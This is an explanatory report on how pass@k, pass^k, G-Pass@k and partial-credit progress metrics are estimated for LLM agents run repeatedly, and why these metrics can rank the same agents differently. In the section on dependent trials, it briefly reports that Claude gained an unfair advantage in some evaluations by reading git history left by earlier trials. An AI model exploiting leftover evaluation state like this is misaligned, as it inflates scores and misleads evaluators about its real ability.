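# Pass@k, best-of-k progress and area-under-progress metrics for LLM agents run repeatedly, and why their rankings disagree

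## What repeated trials of an agent produce

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to software that lets it call tools, read the results and continue until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. The same agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and combine the results into a score, and the choice of score can change which of two agents ranks higher.

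Two agents can rank differently on the same set of attempts, depending on the metric. Suppose an evaluator runs agents A and B four times on each of the same four customer-service tasks. Agent A solves every task at least once but none of them every time, and succeeds in 7 of its 16 attempts. Agent B solves two tasks in all four attempts and never solves the other two, so it succeeds in 8 of 16. B has a slightly higher overall success rate. A wins four to two on the number of tasks solved at least once, while B wins two to zero on the number solved every time.

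### Agents, tasks, trials and graders

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness (also called a "scaffold") is the program around it that supplies the prompts, runs the tool calls and feeds the results back. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists what a harness controls, including the step budget, how much of the history stays in view, when to retry and which actions need a person's approval. All of this can change the score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix. It solved on average 63.5% of them in one harness and 34.9% in the other. An evaluation therefore ranks the pair of model and harness, and "agent" means that pair from here on.

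Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the other terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task, and a grader scores the attempt. Some graders read the trial's transcript, and others check its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The transcript and outcome can conflict, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation.

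*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service tasks. A second language model plays the customer, the agent uses its tools to resolve the request, and a program then compares the final database with the expected one. The result is either success or failure, with no partial credit. SWE-bench Verified also grades each trial this way, using unit tests.

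### Why identical runs differ

Most of the variation comes from sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the system draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, where the system always picks the most probable token.

That remainder comes largely from the inference engine, the server software that runs the model. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay from an AI company, traces it to server load. The engine processes requests in batches whose size varies with load, and batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. The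 company sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

A small difference in wording hardly matters in a short answer, but it can matter a great deal for an agent, which builds on its own earlier words. Bjarnason and colleagues found two runs of one agent, on a task in the web framework Django, that matched for 93 tokens and differed at the 94th. One run proposed to "search for" a class, then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The other proposed to "check" the source code, then searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

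The environment also adds variation when a tool responds slowly or a machine runs short of memory. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, recalibrated its limits on time, processors and memory for version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Over longer periods, the environment can also drift because outside software that the tasks depend on changes after the benchmark is released. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, lists this among the defects that benchmarks accumulate.

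A simulated user is another language model whose output also varies between trials. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) set the temperature to zero on τ-bench but still averaged five runs to account for randomness in the simulated customer.

A grader can vary in the same way if it is a language model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, measured this separately by having its judge grade the same finished transcripts three times. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 percentage points for an agent built on GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for one built on Kimi 2.6. Full reruns of agents built on those models gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70. Three runs are too few to say which source of variation is larger, but the judge's share is clearly not negligible.

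### The table of tasks by trials

Repeated trials of an agent produce a table with one row per task and one column per trial. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business workflows called Thinkingbox, each agent's table has 507 rows and 20 columns, or 10,140 trials. Here, n is the number of trials run on each task, 20 in this case, and k is the number of trials a metric is defined over. For example, an evaluator with n = 20 can estimate how often an agent would succeed at least once in k = 5 trials.

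In the simplest table, each cell records whether a trial succeeded or failed. Each row has a probability p, the chance that one trial of this agent succeeds on this task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats p as a fixed but unknown number that depends on the task, the agent and the grader together, so a task that is hard for one agent may be easy for another. The share of successes in the row only estimates p, so two tasks with the same p can easily show 2 and 3 successes out of 4.

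A trial can also receive partial credit. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) splits each task into subgoals, written as plain sentences such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A language model judges each subgoal separately, several times, and the majority vote decides whether the agent achieved it. Progress is the share of subgoals achieved, from 0 to 1. On one airline task, half of an agent's 20 trials ended at a progress of 0.6 and another 35% at 0.4. Pass/fail scoring would have recorded both groups only as failures.

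In Chong and colleagues' setup, a trial is a whole conversation, and they measure progress after every turn (one exchange between user and agent). The cell then holds a curve, which shows when the agent made progress as well as how much. The curve never falls, because they assume that a subgoal stays achieved once the agent has achieved it.

Here is the invented example from the beginning, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and with k = n = 4.

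| Task | A: trials 1–4 | A: mean | A: best | A: all | B: trials 1–4 | B: mean | B: best | B: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 1 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 0 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over tasks | | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.00 | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

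The calculation first reduces each row, which holds the trials of one task, to a single number, then averages those numbers over tasks. The order of these steps doesn't affect the mean if every task has the same number of trials, but it greatly affects the best score. Agent A never solved more than two of the four tasks in a single pass, so its best pass scores 0.50, while the average of its per-task bests is 1.00. The score of 1.00 applies to someone who can retry each task separately and keep whichever attempt worked.

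### Three choices behind every score

Any score computed from such a table depends on what the evaluator records in each trial, how they combine the trials of each task, and how they average across tasks.

A trial's record may be success or failure, final progress, or the whole progress curve. Even recording only success or failure requires a rule for trials that break down for reasons outside the agent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts a failed connection to the model as a failed trial. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), an evaluation of how agents recover from failures, allows one retry after a transport failure and none after a completed wrong answer. An agent on an unreliable server would score lower under the first rule.

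An agent's trials can be combined by taking their mean, taking the best one, or checking whether all of them succeeded. Changing the method reversed the ranking of A and B.

Evaluations usually average results across tasks with equal weights, which assumes that every task matters equally. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on one task and 0.8 on another. If users bring the harder task three times out of four, the agent's success rate in use is 0.35, whereas the equal-weight average is 0.50.

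| Metric | Recorded in a trial | Trials combined by | Tasks combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (mean success rate) | success or failure | mean | average |
| pass@k | success or failure | best: at least one success in k | average |
| pass^k (read "pass hat k") | success or failure | all: success in every one of k | average |
| Mean progress | final progress | mean | average |
| Best-of-k progress (MaxProgressRate@k) | final progress | best of k | average |
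| AUC (area under the progress curve) | whole curve | mean or best | average |
| Progress per turn (PPT) | final progress and the turns taken to reach it | mean or best | average |
| Coverage curve (Cover@τ) | success or failure | mean | share of tasks with a success rate of at least τ, for every τ |

Chong and colleagues report the best of k trials for AUC and progress per turn, so an agent's published figure for either metric describes its most efficient conversation on each task, not its typical one. The coverage curve is the only entry that does not average over tasks. It shows the spread between easy and hard tasks but does not give a single number.

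### When trials are not independent

The standard formulas for pass@k and pass^k treat the trials of one task as independent, each with the same success probability p. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) analyzes trials that instead share some hidden condition. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task with probability 0.8 on days when its server is healthy and 0.2 on days when it is not, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Its overall p is 0.5. Two independent trials would both succeed 25% of the time, and at least one would succeed 75% of the time. If both trials always fall on the same day, these figures become 34% and 66%. The paper proves that, compared with the independent formulas, a shared condition can only raise the chance that all trials succeed and lower the chance that at least one does.

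The assumption applies within each task, not across the whole benchmark. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) reports that USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts. If p were 33.2% for every task, the expected five-attempt figure would be about 87%. The actual figure is lower because the agent has almost no chance of solving some tasks, so four more attempts at those gain very little. The shortfall is therefore not evidence of dependence between trials.

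In practice, trials often depend on one another because earlier trials leave state behind. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every trial, and reports that in some internal evaluations Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of code changes) from previous trials. Caches can also make trials dependent, without any action by the agent. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, warns that some providers store a response and return it again when they receive an identical request. An evaluator may then count one draw several times.

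Some agents are designed to keep earlier attempts in context when they retry. The coding agent Verdent solved 76.1% of issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts in the same context, whereas three independent attempts would be expected to solve 98.6%. *Why Retrying Fails* attributes the gap to the failed attempts that remain in the context. That may be right, but differences in task difficulty would produce the same kind of gap, and the paper's model fits the 81.2% closely because one of its parameters was computed from that figure. A second attempt made with the first still in context is not a fresh trial. Someone evaluating such an agent can count the whole sequence of attempts as one trial and repeat the sequence from a clean start.

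The agent can also change during the evaluation while its name stays the same. InfoQ (2025) reported that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 31, 2025, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) did not mark the incident as resolved until September 17. A harness can change too. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a March 26 update to its coding agent Claude Code, which was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Instead, a bug caused the update to clear the reasoning again at every turn, which made the agent forgetful. Trials from before and after such a change have different values of p, so a row that mixes them estimates neither value.

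Outages and shared resource limits can affect many trials at once. If a provider fails for ten minutes and the evaluator counts errors as failures, a whole block of trials scores 0 for the same reason. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that, with this kind of dependence, 2,000 responses can carry much less information than 2,000 independent trials, so error bars that assume independence are too narrow.

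Evaluators can reduce these problems but not rule them out. *AgentAssay* randomises the order of trials and recommends finishing a test in less time than usually passes between model updates. It also varies the temperature from trial to trial to defeat caches, which seems a doubtful trade-off because an agent may well have a different p at a different temperature. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* used fresh contexts and a shuffled order, but acknowledges that neither step establishes that the provider's samples are independent. For evaluators outside the provider, the practical course is to keep the order of the trials and any server or session identifiers, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* advises, so that they can group trials that shared a condition in the analysis.

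## Pass@k and pass^k: at least one success, or success every time

Suppose an agent succeeds on a task with probability p in each of k independent trials. All k trials succeed with probability p^k. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k is the average of p^k over a benchmark's tasks, and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k is 1, both equal the average of p.

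Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give some real values of p. They print three programming problems along with the probability that a single attempt by their model, Codex, solves each one: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formulas then give these scores:

| p (pass@1) | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.349 |
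| 0.17 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.000 |
| Average: 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 | 0.116 |

The model usually solves the problem with p = 0.17 at least once in ten attempts, but that problem adds almost nothing to pass^10, which requires every attempt to succeed. Even on the easy problem, which the model fails one time in ten, it succeeds in all ten trials only 35% of the time.

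### From generated code to customer service

The metric began with generated code, where tests can check every attempt automatically. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode into C++. The system tried candidate programs in order of probability until one passed the public test cases or it ran out of trials. It then submitted a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. Their main metric, "success rate at B", was the share of problems solved within B trials. With B = 100, their best method reached 44.7%, compared with about 25% for the most probable translation alone. The trials were not independent samples, because a compiler error in one could change which candidate the system tried next.

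Chen and colleagues credited the metric to Kulal and colleagues but called it pass@k. They described it as drawing k samples per problem and counting the problem as solved if any passes. They drew 200 samples for each of 164 problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognize the attempt that worked. Chen and colleagues compare it to an oracle that knows the unit tests and picks the best of the k samples. When a fine-tuned version of Codex generated 100 samples per problem, using the tests to pick the best one solved 77.5% of the problems. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, which doesn't require the tests, solved 44.5%.

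A customer-service agent has no such oracle and usually gets one chance with each customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes pass@k as suitable for tasks where the aim is to find a solution, and introduces pass^k for tasks that need consistency. The paper's best agent, built on GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of single trials on retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

### Estimating both metrics by counting subsets

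An evaluator doesn't know p, only that an agent succeeded c times in n trials. The standard estimators give the fraction of all possible groups of k trials, drawn from those n, that meet the criterion.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. A group contains only failures if all its members come from the n − c failed trials, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. There are C(c, k) groups that contain only successes. For one task, the estimates are therefore:

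- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, k) is zero when a is smaller than k, because there are too few trials to fill a group.

With n = 8 and k = 4, there are 70 possible groups of four runs. If the agent succeeded twice, its six failures form 15 groups with no success, so pass@4 is 55/70, or 0.786. If it succeeded six times, its six successes form 15 groups with no failure, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.214.

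Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the true value over many repetitions of the evaluation. Chen and colleagues prove this for pass@k with a binomial sum, but a shorter argument covers both metrics. For pass^k, any four of the eight trials, chosen before they are run, are independent and so all succeed with probability p^4. The estimator averages over 70 such groups, each with the same expected value, so its expected value is also p^4. The groups share trials, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its average.

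The argument works for any n that is at least k, so an evaluator who runs 8 trials per task can compare pass@4 scores with one who runs 20, although 20 trials give a more precise score. The formula can be awkward to calculate directly because it involves numbers as large as C(200, 100), which has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues therefore supply code that multiplies out the ratio one term at a time.

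### Why the observed success rate is a poor substitute for p

Plug-in estimates, which put the observed rate c/n into the original formulas in place of p, make pass@k too low and pass^k too high. For two successes in eight, the plug-in estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 0.75^4, or 0.684, compared with 0.786 from the subset count. For six successes in eight, the plug-in estimate of pass^4 is 0.75^4, or 0.316, compared with 0.214 from the subset count.

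This happens because the plug-in formula can use the same trial more than once. Suppose someone picks four different trials at random from the eight, six of which succeeded. The probability that all four are successes is 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5, because each success picked leaves one fewer for the next pick. The plug-in formula instead multiplies four factors of 6/8, as if each trial went back into the pool after being picked. A trial picked twice has the same result both times, so runs of all successes or all failures look more common than they would be among fresh trials.

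An agent whose p is 0.75 does have a pass^4 of 0.316, but the evaluator doesn't know p, and eight trials of that agent will often produce more or fewer than six successes. Eight successes give a plug-in estimate of 1.00, which is 0.68 too high, while four successes give 0.06, which is only 0.25 too low. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the plug-in estimate for this agent is 0.393, whereas the subset estimate averages 0.316. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, p^k is convex (its graph curves upward), so random variation in the observed success rate raises the average plug-in estimate. The graph of 1 − (1 − p)^k curves downward, so the same variation lowers the average plug-in estimate of pass@k.

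More trials reduce the bias, but slowly. Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in estimate still underestimated pass@k even when n was more than five times k. A model can therefore appear to improve just because the evaluator drew more samples.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing information-retrieval agents, gives the example of 8 successes in 10 trials, for which the subset estimates are 100% for pass@8 and 2.2% for pass^8. It interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but if the agent's p on that task really is 0.8, that chance is 16.8%. With ten trials, the pass^8 estimate jumps from 2.2% for 8 successes to 20% for 9 and 100% for 10, so it is reliable only when averaged over many tasks or repetitions. A reliable pass^8 estimate for one particular task requires far more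 than ten trials.

### Calculating per task before averaging

Another error is to average success rates across tasks before applying the formulas. In the invented example above, Agent B's pass@4, pass^4 and overall success rate are all 0.50. Putting that overall rate into the formulas gives a pass@4 of 0.94 and a pass^4 of 0.06, which would be the scores of an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task.

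The USEagent figures above showed how far a pooled rate can overstate pass@5, and it can understate pass^5 just as seriously. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for the coding model DeepSWE-preview in a harness called R2E-Gym. Raising the pooled 34.4% to the fifth power would give a pass^5 of about 0.5%.

Pooling runs across tasks makes pass@k too high and pass^k too low, the reverse of the plug-in error. Both errors arise because the formulas are curved in p. A plug-in estimate includes chance variation in c/n as if it were real variation in p, while a pooled estimate leaves out the real variation in p between tasks. Calculating the subset estimate for each task and then averaging, as Milletarì and Kundu describe, avoids both errors.

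### When the number of trials equals k

*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that evaluators typically run only k trials per task (n = k), mainly to save on inference. Each task then has only one group of k trials, so its score is either 0 or 1 instead of an average over several groups.

*Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures* (2025) explains this reduction for its own setup, in which a model gives five answers for each hardware error and passes if at least one is right. In *Claw-Eval*, an agent benchmark with the same design, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three trials of each task and counted a trial as passed if its score exceeded 0.75. Their Pass@3 is the share of tasks an agent passed at least once, and their Pass^3 is the share it passed all three times.

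These scores are unbiased too, but they are noisier. Consider again the task with two successes in eight trials. An evaluator who had stopped after four trials would have recorded a pass@4 of 1 if either success fell among those four, and 0 otherwise. The figure of 0.786 from all eight trials is the average of the 70 results that such a four-trial evaluation could have produced. Chen and colleagues gave up n = k for this reason, and Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, likewise warn that the variance is highest as k approaches n. (A later section covers standard errors.)

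Setting n equal to k also discards information. With three trials, an agent that succeeds once on a task and an agent that succeeds twice both get a pass@3 of 1 and a pass^3 of 0.

The plug-in estimate avoids this all-or-nothing scoring, and at least one agent benchmark appears to use it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports a pass^20 of 10.93% for Qwen3.8-27B. With n = 20, the subset estimate would be the share of the 507 tasks that the agent solved every time. No whole number of tasks gives 10.93%, since 55 tasks would give 10.85% and 56 would give 11.05%. The figure is probably a plug-in estimate, in which a task with 19 successes contributes 0.36 instead of 0. If so, the true pass^20 is probably somewhat lower.

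### Why scores at different k are not comparable

On any task that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, pass@k rises with k and pass^k falls. If one agent has p = 0.3 on every task and another has p = 0.6, the first has a pass@8 of 0.94 and the second has a pass@2 of 0.84. Ranking them by those two scores would put the first agent ahead, although it succeeds half as often.

There is also no general formula for converting a score at one k to a score at another, because the change depends on how p varies across tasks. Agent B scores 0.50 on both metrics at every k because p is either 0 or 1 on each of its tasks. An agent with p = 0.5 on every task has the same pass@1, but its pass@4 is 0.94.

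Published evaluations use different values of k. Ye and colleagues report k = 3, Bjarnason and colleagues k = 5, Yao and colleagues k = 8, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* k = 20. An evaluator with n trials per task can calculate both metrics for every k up to n without running more trials, and reporting several values makes it easier to find one that other evaluations also report. Estimating the metrics for k greater than n requires assumptions about p, which a later section discusses.

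The best sampling temperature can depend on k. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work. If a paper reports each score at its own best temperature, the two scores come from different configurations of the model.

### G-Pass@k: requiring a set share of successes

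Liu and colleagues define G-Pass@k to cover requirements between one success in k and k successes in k. It is the probability that at least a share τ of k trials succeed, rounding up to a whole number of trials. (This τ is unrelated to τ-bench.) G-Pass@k becomes pass@k as τ approaches 0, where one success is enough, and pass^k at τ = 1.

The estimator counts groups again. The number of groups with exactly j successes is C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j), since j members come from the successes and the rest from the failures. Adding this up from the smallest permitted j to k, then dividing by C(n, k), gives the estimate for one task. With n = 8 and k = 4:

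| Successes in 8 trials | At least 1 of 4 (pass@4) | At least 2 of 4 (τ = 0.5) | At least 3 of 4 (τ = 0.75) | All 4 (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.214 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.757 | 0.243 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.214 |

Pass@4 barely distinguishes four successes from six, and pass^4 does not distinguish two from four by much. The middle columns separate them clearly.

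Liu and colleagues also define a summary score, mG-Pass@k, which averages G-Pass@k over all required success counts above k/2. For k = 4, it is the mean of the last two columns, or 0.00, 0.13 and 0.50 for the three rows.

They tested these metrics on mathematics problems, with 48 attempts per problem and k = 16. DeepSeek R1 scored 83.6% when at least half of the 16 attempts had to be right, 79.1% when three quarters had to be, and 69.5% when all had to be. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 74.9%, 65.8% and 40.1% at the same thresholds. R1's lead grew from 9 percentage points to 29 as the requirement became stricter, which a comparison at a single threshold would have missed.

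*OpenGameEval* (2026) applies the same approach to agents that program inside a game engine. From 16 attempts per task, it estimates the probability that a random five of them include at least one success (pass@5), at least three (cons@5) or all five (all@5). In the notation above, cons@5 is G-Pass@5 with τ = 0.6, and all@5 is pass^5.

The coverage curve also has a threshold τ, but this one applies to p itself, not to the number of successes among k trials.

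### One name for several quantities

The label "pass@k" does not show how many trials were used to compute a score. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a paper on program repair, notes that most work since 2021 uses the subset estimator, but at least one later paper seems to have kept the older method with n = k. Both methods estimate the same quantity, so neither systematically favors a model, but the older one is noisier.

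"Pass@1" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the average over many trials per task or the result of a single run through the benchmark, and Bjarnason and colleagues say that most agent papers use a single run. In their own experiments, the gap between an agent's lowest and highest single-run scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A single run also rules out any larger k, because pass@k metrics can differ from mean accuracy only when there are at least two trials per task (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*).

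A bigger difference arises when later attempts build on earlier ones. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical proofs written for the proof checker Lean, gives the subset formula for independent samples. But for its repair-based solver, "Pass@32" means that one continuing attempt to repair a proof succeeds within 32 turns, which in this report's terms is pass@1 with a 32-turn limit. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), also on theorem proving, uses the separate term "sequential pass@k" for attempts that adapt to earlier ones.

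Some authors apply the formula to test cases instead of attempts, taking n to be the number of test cases for a single submission. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes this practice. A program that passes six of its eight tests has failed the task, but with n = 8, c = 6 and k = 4, the formula gives a pass@4 of 1, because any four of the tests include at least two that the program passed.

Liu and colleagues write pass^k, which requires success in all k trials, as "G-Pass@k" with no threshold subscript. A reader who doesn't notice that the subscript is missing could mistake the score for a more lenient one.

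## Partial credit: mean progress and best-of-k progress

Pass/fail scoring gives every incomplete trial a 0. An agent that finds and books the right flight but forgets to tell the customer the price scores the same as one that never looks up a flight. Progress gives partial credit by measuring the share of a task's subgoals that the agent has achieved by the end of the trial. To calculate it, an evaluator needs a list of subgoals and some way to tell whether the agent achieved each one.

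### From AgentBoard's subgoals to grading notes

*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a "progress rate" because many agent benchmarks were so hard that most models had success rates near zero. For example, it splits the task of putting a clean egg in the microwave into four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises progress from 0 to 0.25. A program checks each subgoal by comparing the state of the environment with a text pattern. For tasks where an agent can approach the goal gradually, such as filling in a spreadsheet, the program instead measures how closely the current state matches the target. Either way, the progress rate is the highest value the agent has reached so far, so an agent that later undoes its work keeps the credit.

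Pattern matching only detects steps that someone foresaw. Ma and colleagues therefore edited about 5% of their problems so that each had a single sequence of subgoals. They also rewrote the subgoals of ScienceWorld, an existing text environment for science experiments, because the originals were sparse and unevenly weighted. To test the metric, four of the paper's authors rated the progress of 60 trials on each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the automatic scores on every task. The metric therefore closely matched the authors' idea of progress, but users of an agent may not share that idea.

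The metric did separate weak models. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, while their average progress was 18.9% and 24.6%.

Chong and colleagues extended the approach to conversations with a simulated user. Their subgoals, plain sentences called "grading notes", cover the agent's tool calls, the order of those calls and what the agent tells the user. Using a language model as the judge removes the need to write checking code for every benchmark, but the judge receives only the trial's log. As Chong and colleagues acknowledge, the judge cannot detect when a tool reports success but the database hasn't changed.

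Claw-Eval, by Ye and colleagues, combines both kinds of grading. Its 300 tasks have 2,159 graded items, or about seven per task. Code checks facts such as whether a file exists or a tool received the right parameters. A language model grades open-ended items such as the quality of a written answer. Items carry different weights, and breaking a safety rule reduces the whole trial's score to zero.

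### Mean progress, best-of-k progress and their link to pass@k

Mean progress is an agent's final progress averaged over all trials of each task, then over tasks. It estimates what the agent achieves in a single trial, so running more trials makes the estimate more precise but does not systematically raise or lower it. Chong and colleagues call it MeanProg@k, where k is simply the number of trials averaged.

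Mean progress does not show how progress is spread across trials. A mean of 0.9 could come from an agent that completes nine trials in ten and makes no progress in the tenth, or from one that misses one subgoal in ten on every trial and never completes a task.

Best-of-k progress, which Chong and colleagues call MaxProgressRate@k, is the highest final progress among k trials of a task, averaged over tasks. They derive it from pass@k. With exactly k trials, pass@k for a task is the highest of k results, where each result is 1 if the trial's progress meets a threshold, such as completing every subgoal, and 0 otherwise. MaxProgressRate@k instead takes the highest of the progress scores, without applying a threshold.

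Applying the threshold before or after taking the maximum gives the same result, because at least one trial reaches the threshold if and only if the best trial does. When n = k, pass@k is therefore the share of tasks on which the agent's best progress reaches the threshold. Ye and colleagues define Pass@3 this way, and their Pass^3 applies the same threshold to the lowest score.

Best-of-k progress is never lower than pass@k with a threshold of 1. If any of the k attempts completes a task, both metrics equal 1 for that task. Otherwise, pass@k is 0 and best-of-k progress is the highest partial score among the attempts.

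The maximum also does not combine trials. If one trial achieves the first two of four subgoals and another achieves the last two, best-of-2 progress is 0.5, even though the agent has achieved every subgoal once. The score may also measure progress that is of no use to the user. For example, if twenty attempts to book a trip all end unfinished, the traveler gains nothing from the most complete one.

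### Estimating the expected best of k

With more than k trials, an evaluator can average the best score over all groups of k trials, as with pass@k. Suppose four trials of a task end with progress of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, and k is 2. The best score is 0.4 in three of the six possible pairs and 1.0 in the other three, so the estimate of best-of-2 progress is 0.70.

Listing every group is impractical for larger numbers, but sorting the scores avoids it. Write x(1) for the lowest score and x(n) for the highest. The score x(i) is the highest in a group of k when the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 scores below it. There are C(i − 1, k − 1) such groups among the C(n, k) possible ones, so the estimate for one task is:

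- best-of-k progress: the sum over i of x(i) × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

For the four trials above:

| Position i | Progress x(i) | Pairs in which it is the highest | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 2/6 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3 | 3/6 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 6 | 1 | 0.70 |

Ties don't cause a problem, because swapping the two scores of 0.4 leaves the total unchanged. The formula gives 0.50 for k = 1, which is the mean of the four scores, and 1.0 for k = 4, which is the highest score. Reporting the best of four trials as "best of 2" would overstate the result by 0.30.

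In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) use an average over groups to prove that this estimator is unbiased, and show that the usual pass@k estimator is the same calculation applied to scores of 0 and 1. They also prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when n is smaller than k.

Best-of-k progress equals pass@k averaged over every possible threshold from 0 to 1. In the example, at least three of the four trials pass at any threshold up to 0.4, so every pair contains a success and pass@2 is 1. Above 0.4, only one trial passes and pass@2 is 0.5. The average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, the same best-of-2 progress as before. Because every threshold counts equally, best-of-k progress gives as much credit for getting from 10% to 20% of a task as for getting from 90% to 100%.

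The highest score has a weight of k/n. The best trial therefore gets a quarter of the weight in a task's estimate when n = 20 and k = 5, and all of it when n = k, as in Chong and colleagues' experiments.

Reversing the weights gives the expected lowest of k, a partial-credit counterpart to pass^k. For the four trials above, worst-of-2 progress is 0.30.

### Earlier and later uses of the expected maximum

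Machine learning researchers used the expected best of several attempts as a metric before anyone applied it to agents. They often train a model many times with different random settings and report the best result, which depends on how many settings they tried. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) proposed "expected validation performance", a curve that shows the expected best result for each number of attempts, k. The paper compared two ways of classifying the sentiment of sentences, with 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected best accuracy when k was below 10, but a convolutional neural network was ahead for larger k.

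Dodge and colleagues used a plug-in estimate, which can count the same trial more than once. For the four trials above, it gives a best-of-2 of 0.65 instead of 0.70. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average whenever the scores vary and k is more than 1, and gave the unbiased formula. In one of their simulations, with 25 scores per model, the bias made the average plug-in estimate rank two document classifiers in the wrong order for k between 20 and 25.

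Tang and colleagues also tested the bootstrap, which calculates confidence intervals by resampling the observed scores many times. At k = 20, even with 50 scores, its 95% intervals contained the true expected maximum only about 70% of the time. Resampling cannot produce a score higher than the highest one observed, so it is a poor guide to how high the best of k might be. Progress cannot exceed 1, so this problem should be less serious on tasks the agent has completed at least once.

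More recent work uses the expected maximum, now usually called max@k, as a training objective. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on mathematics problems with different values of k. The version trained for k = 8 solved 42.6% of problems within eight attempts, against 37.1% for the version trained for single attempts. With one attempt, the k = 8 version solved fewer problems, 20.7% against 22.2%. Training for the best of several attempts can therefore make the ranking of two versions of the same model depend on the number of attempts allowed.

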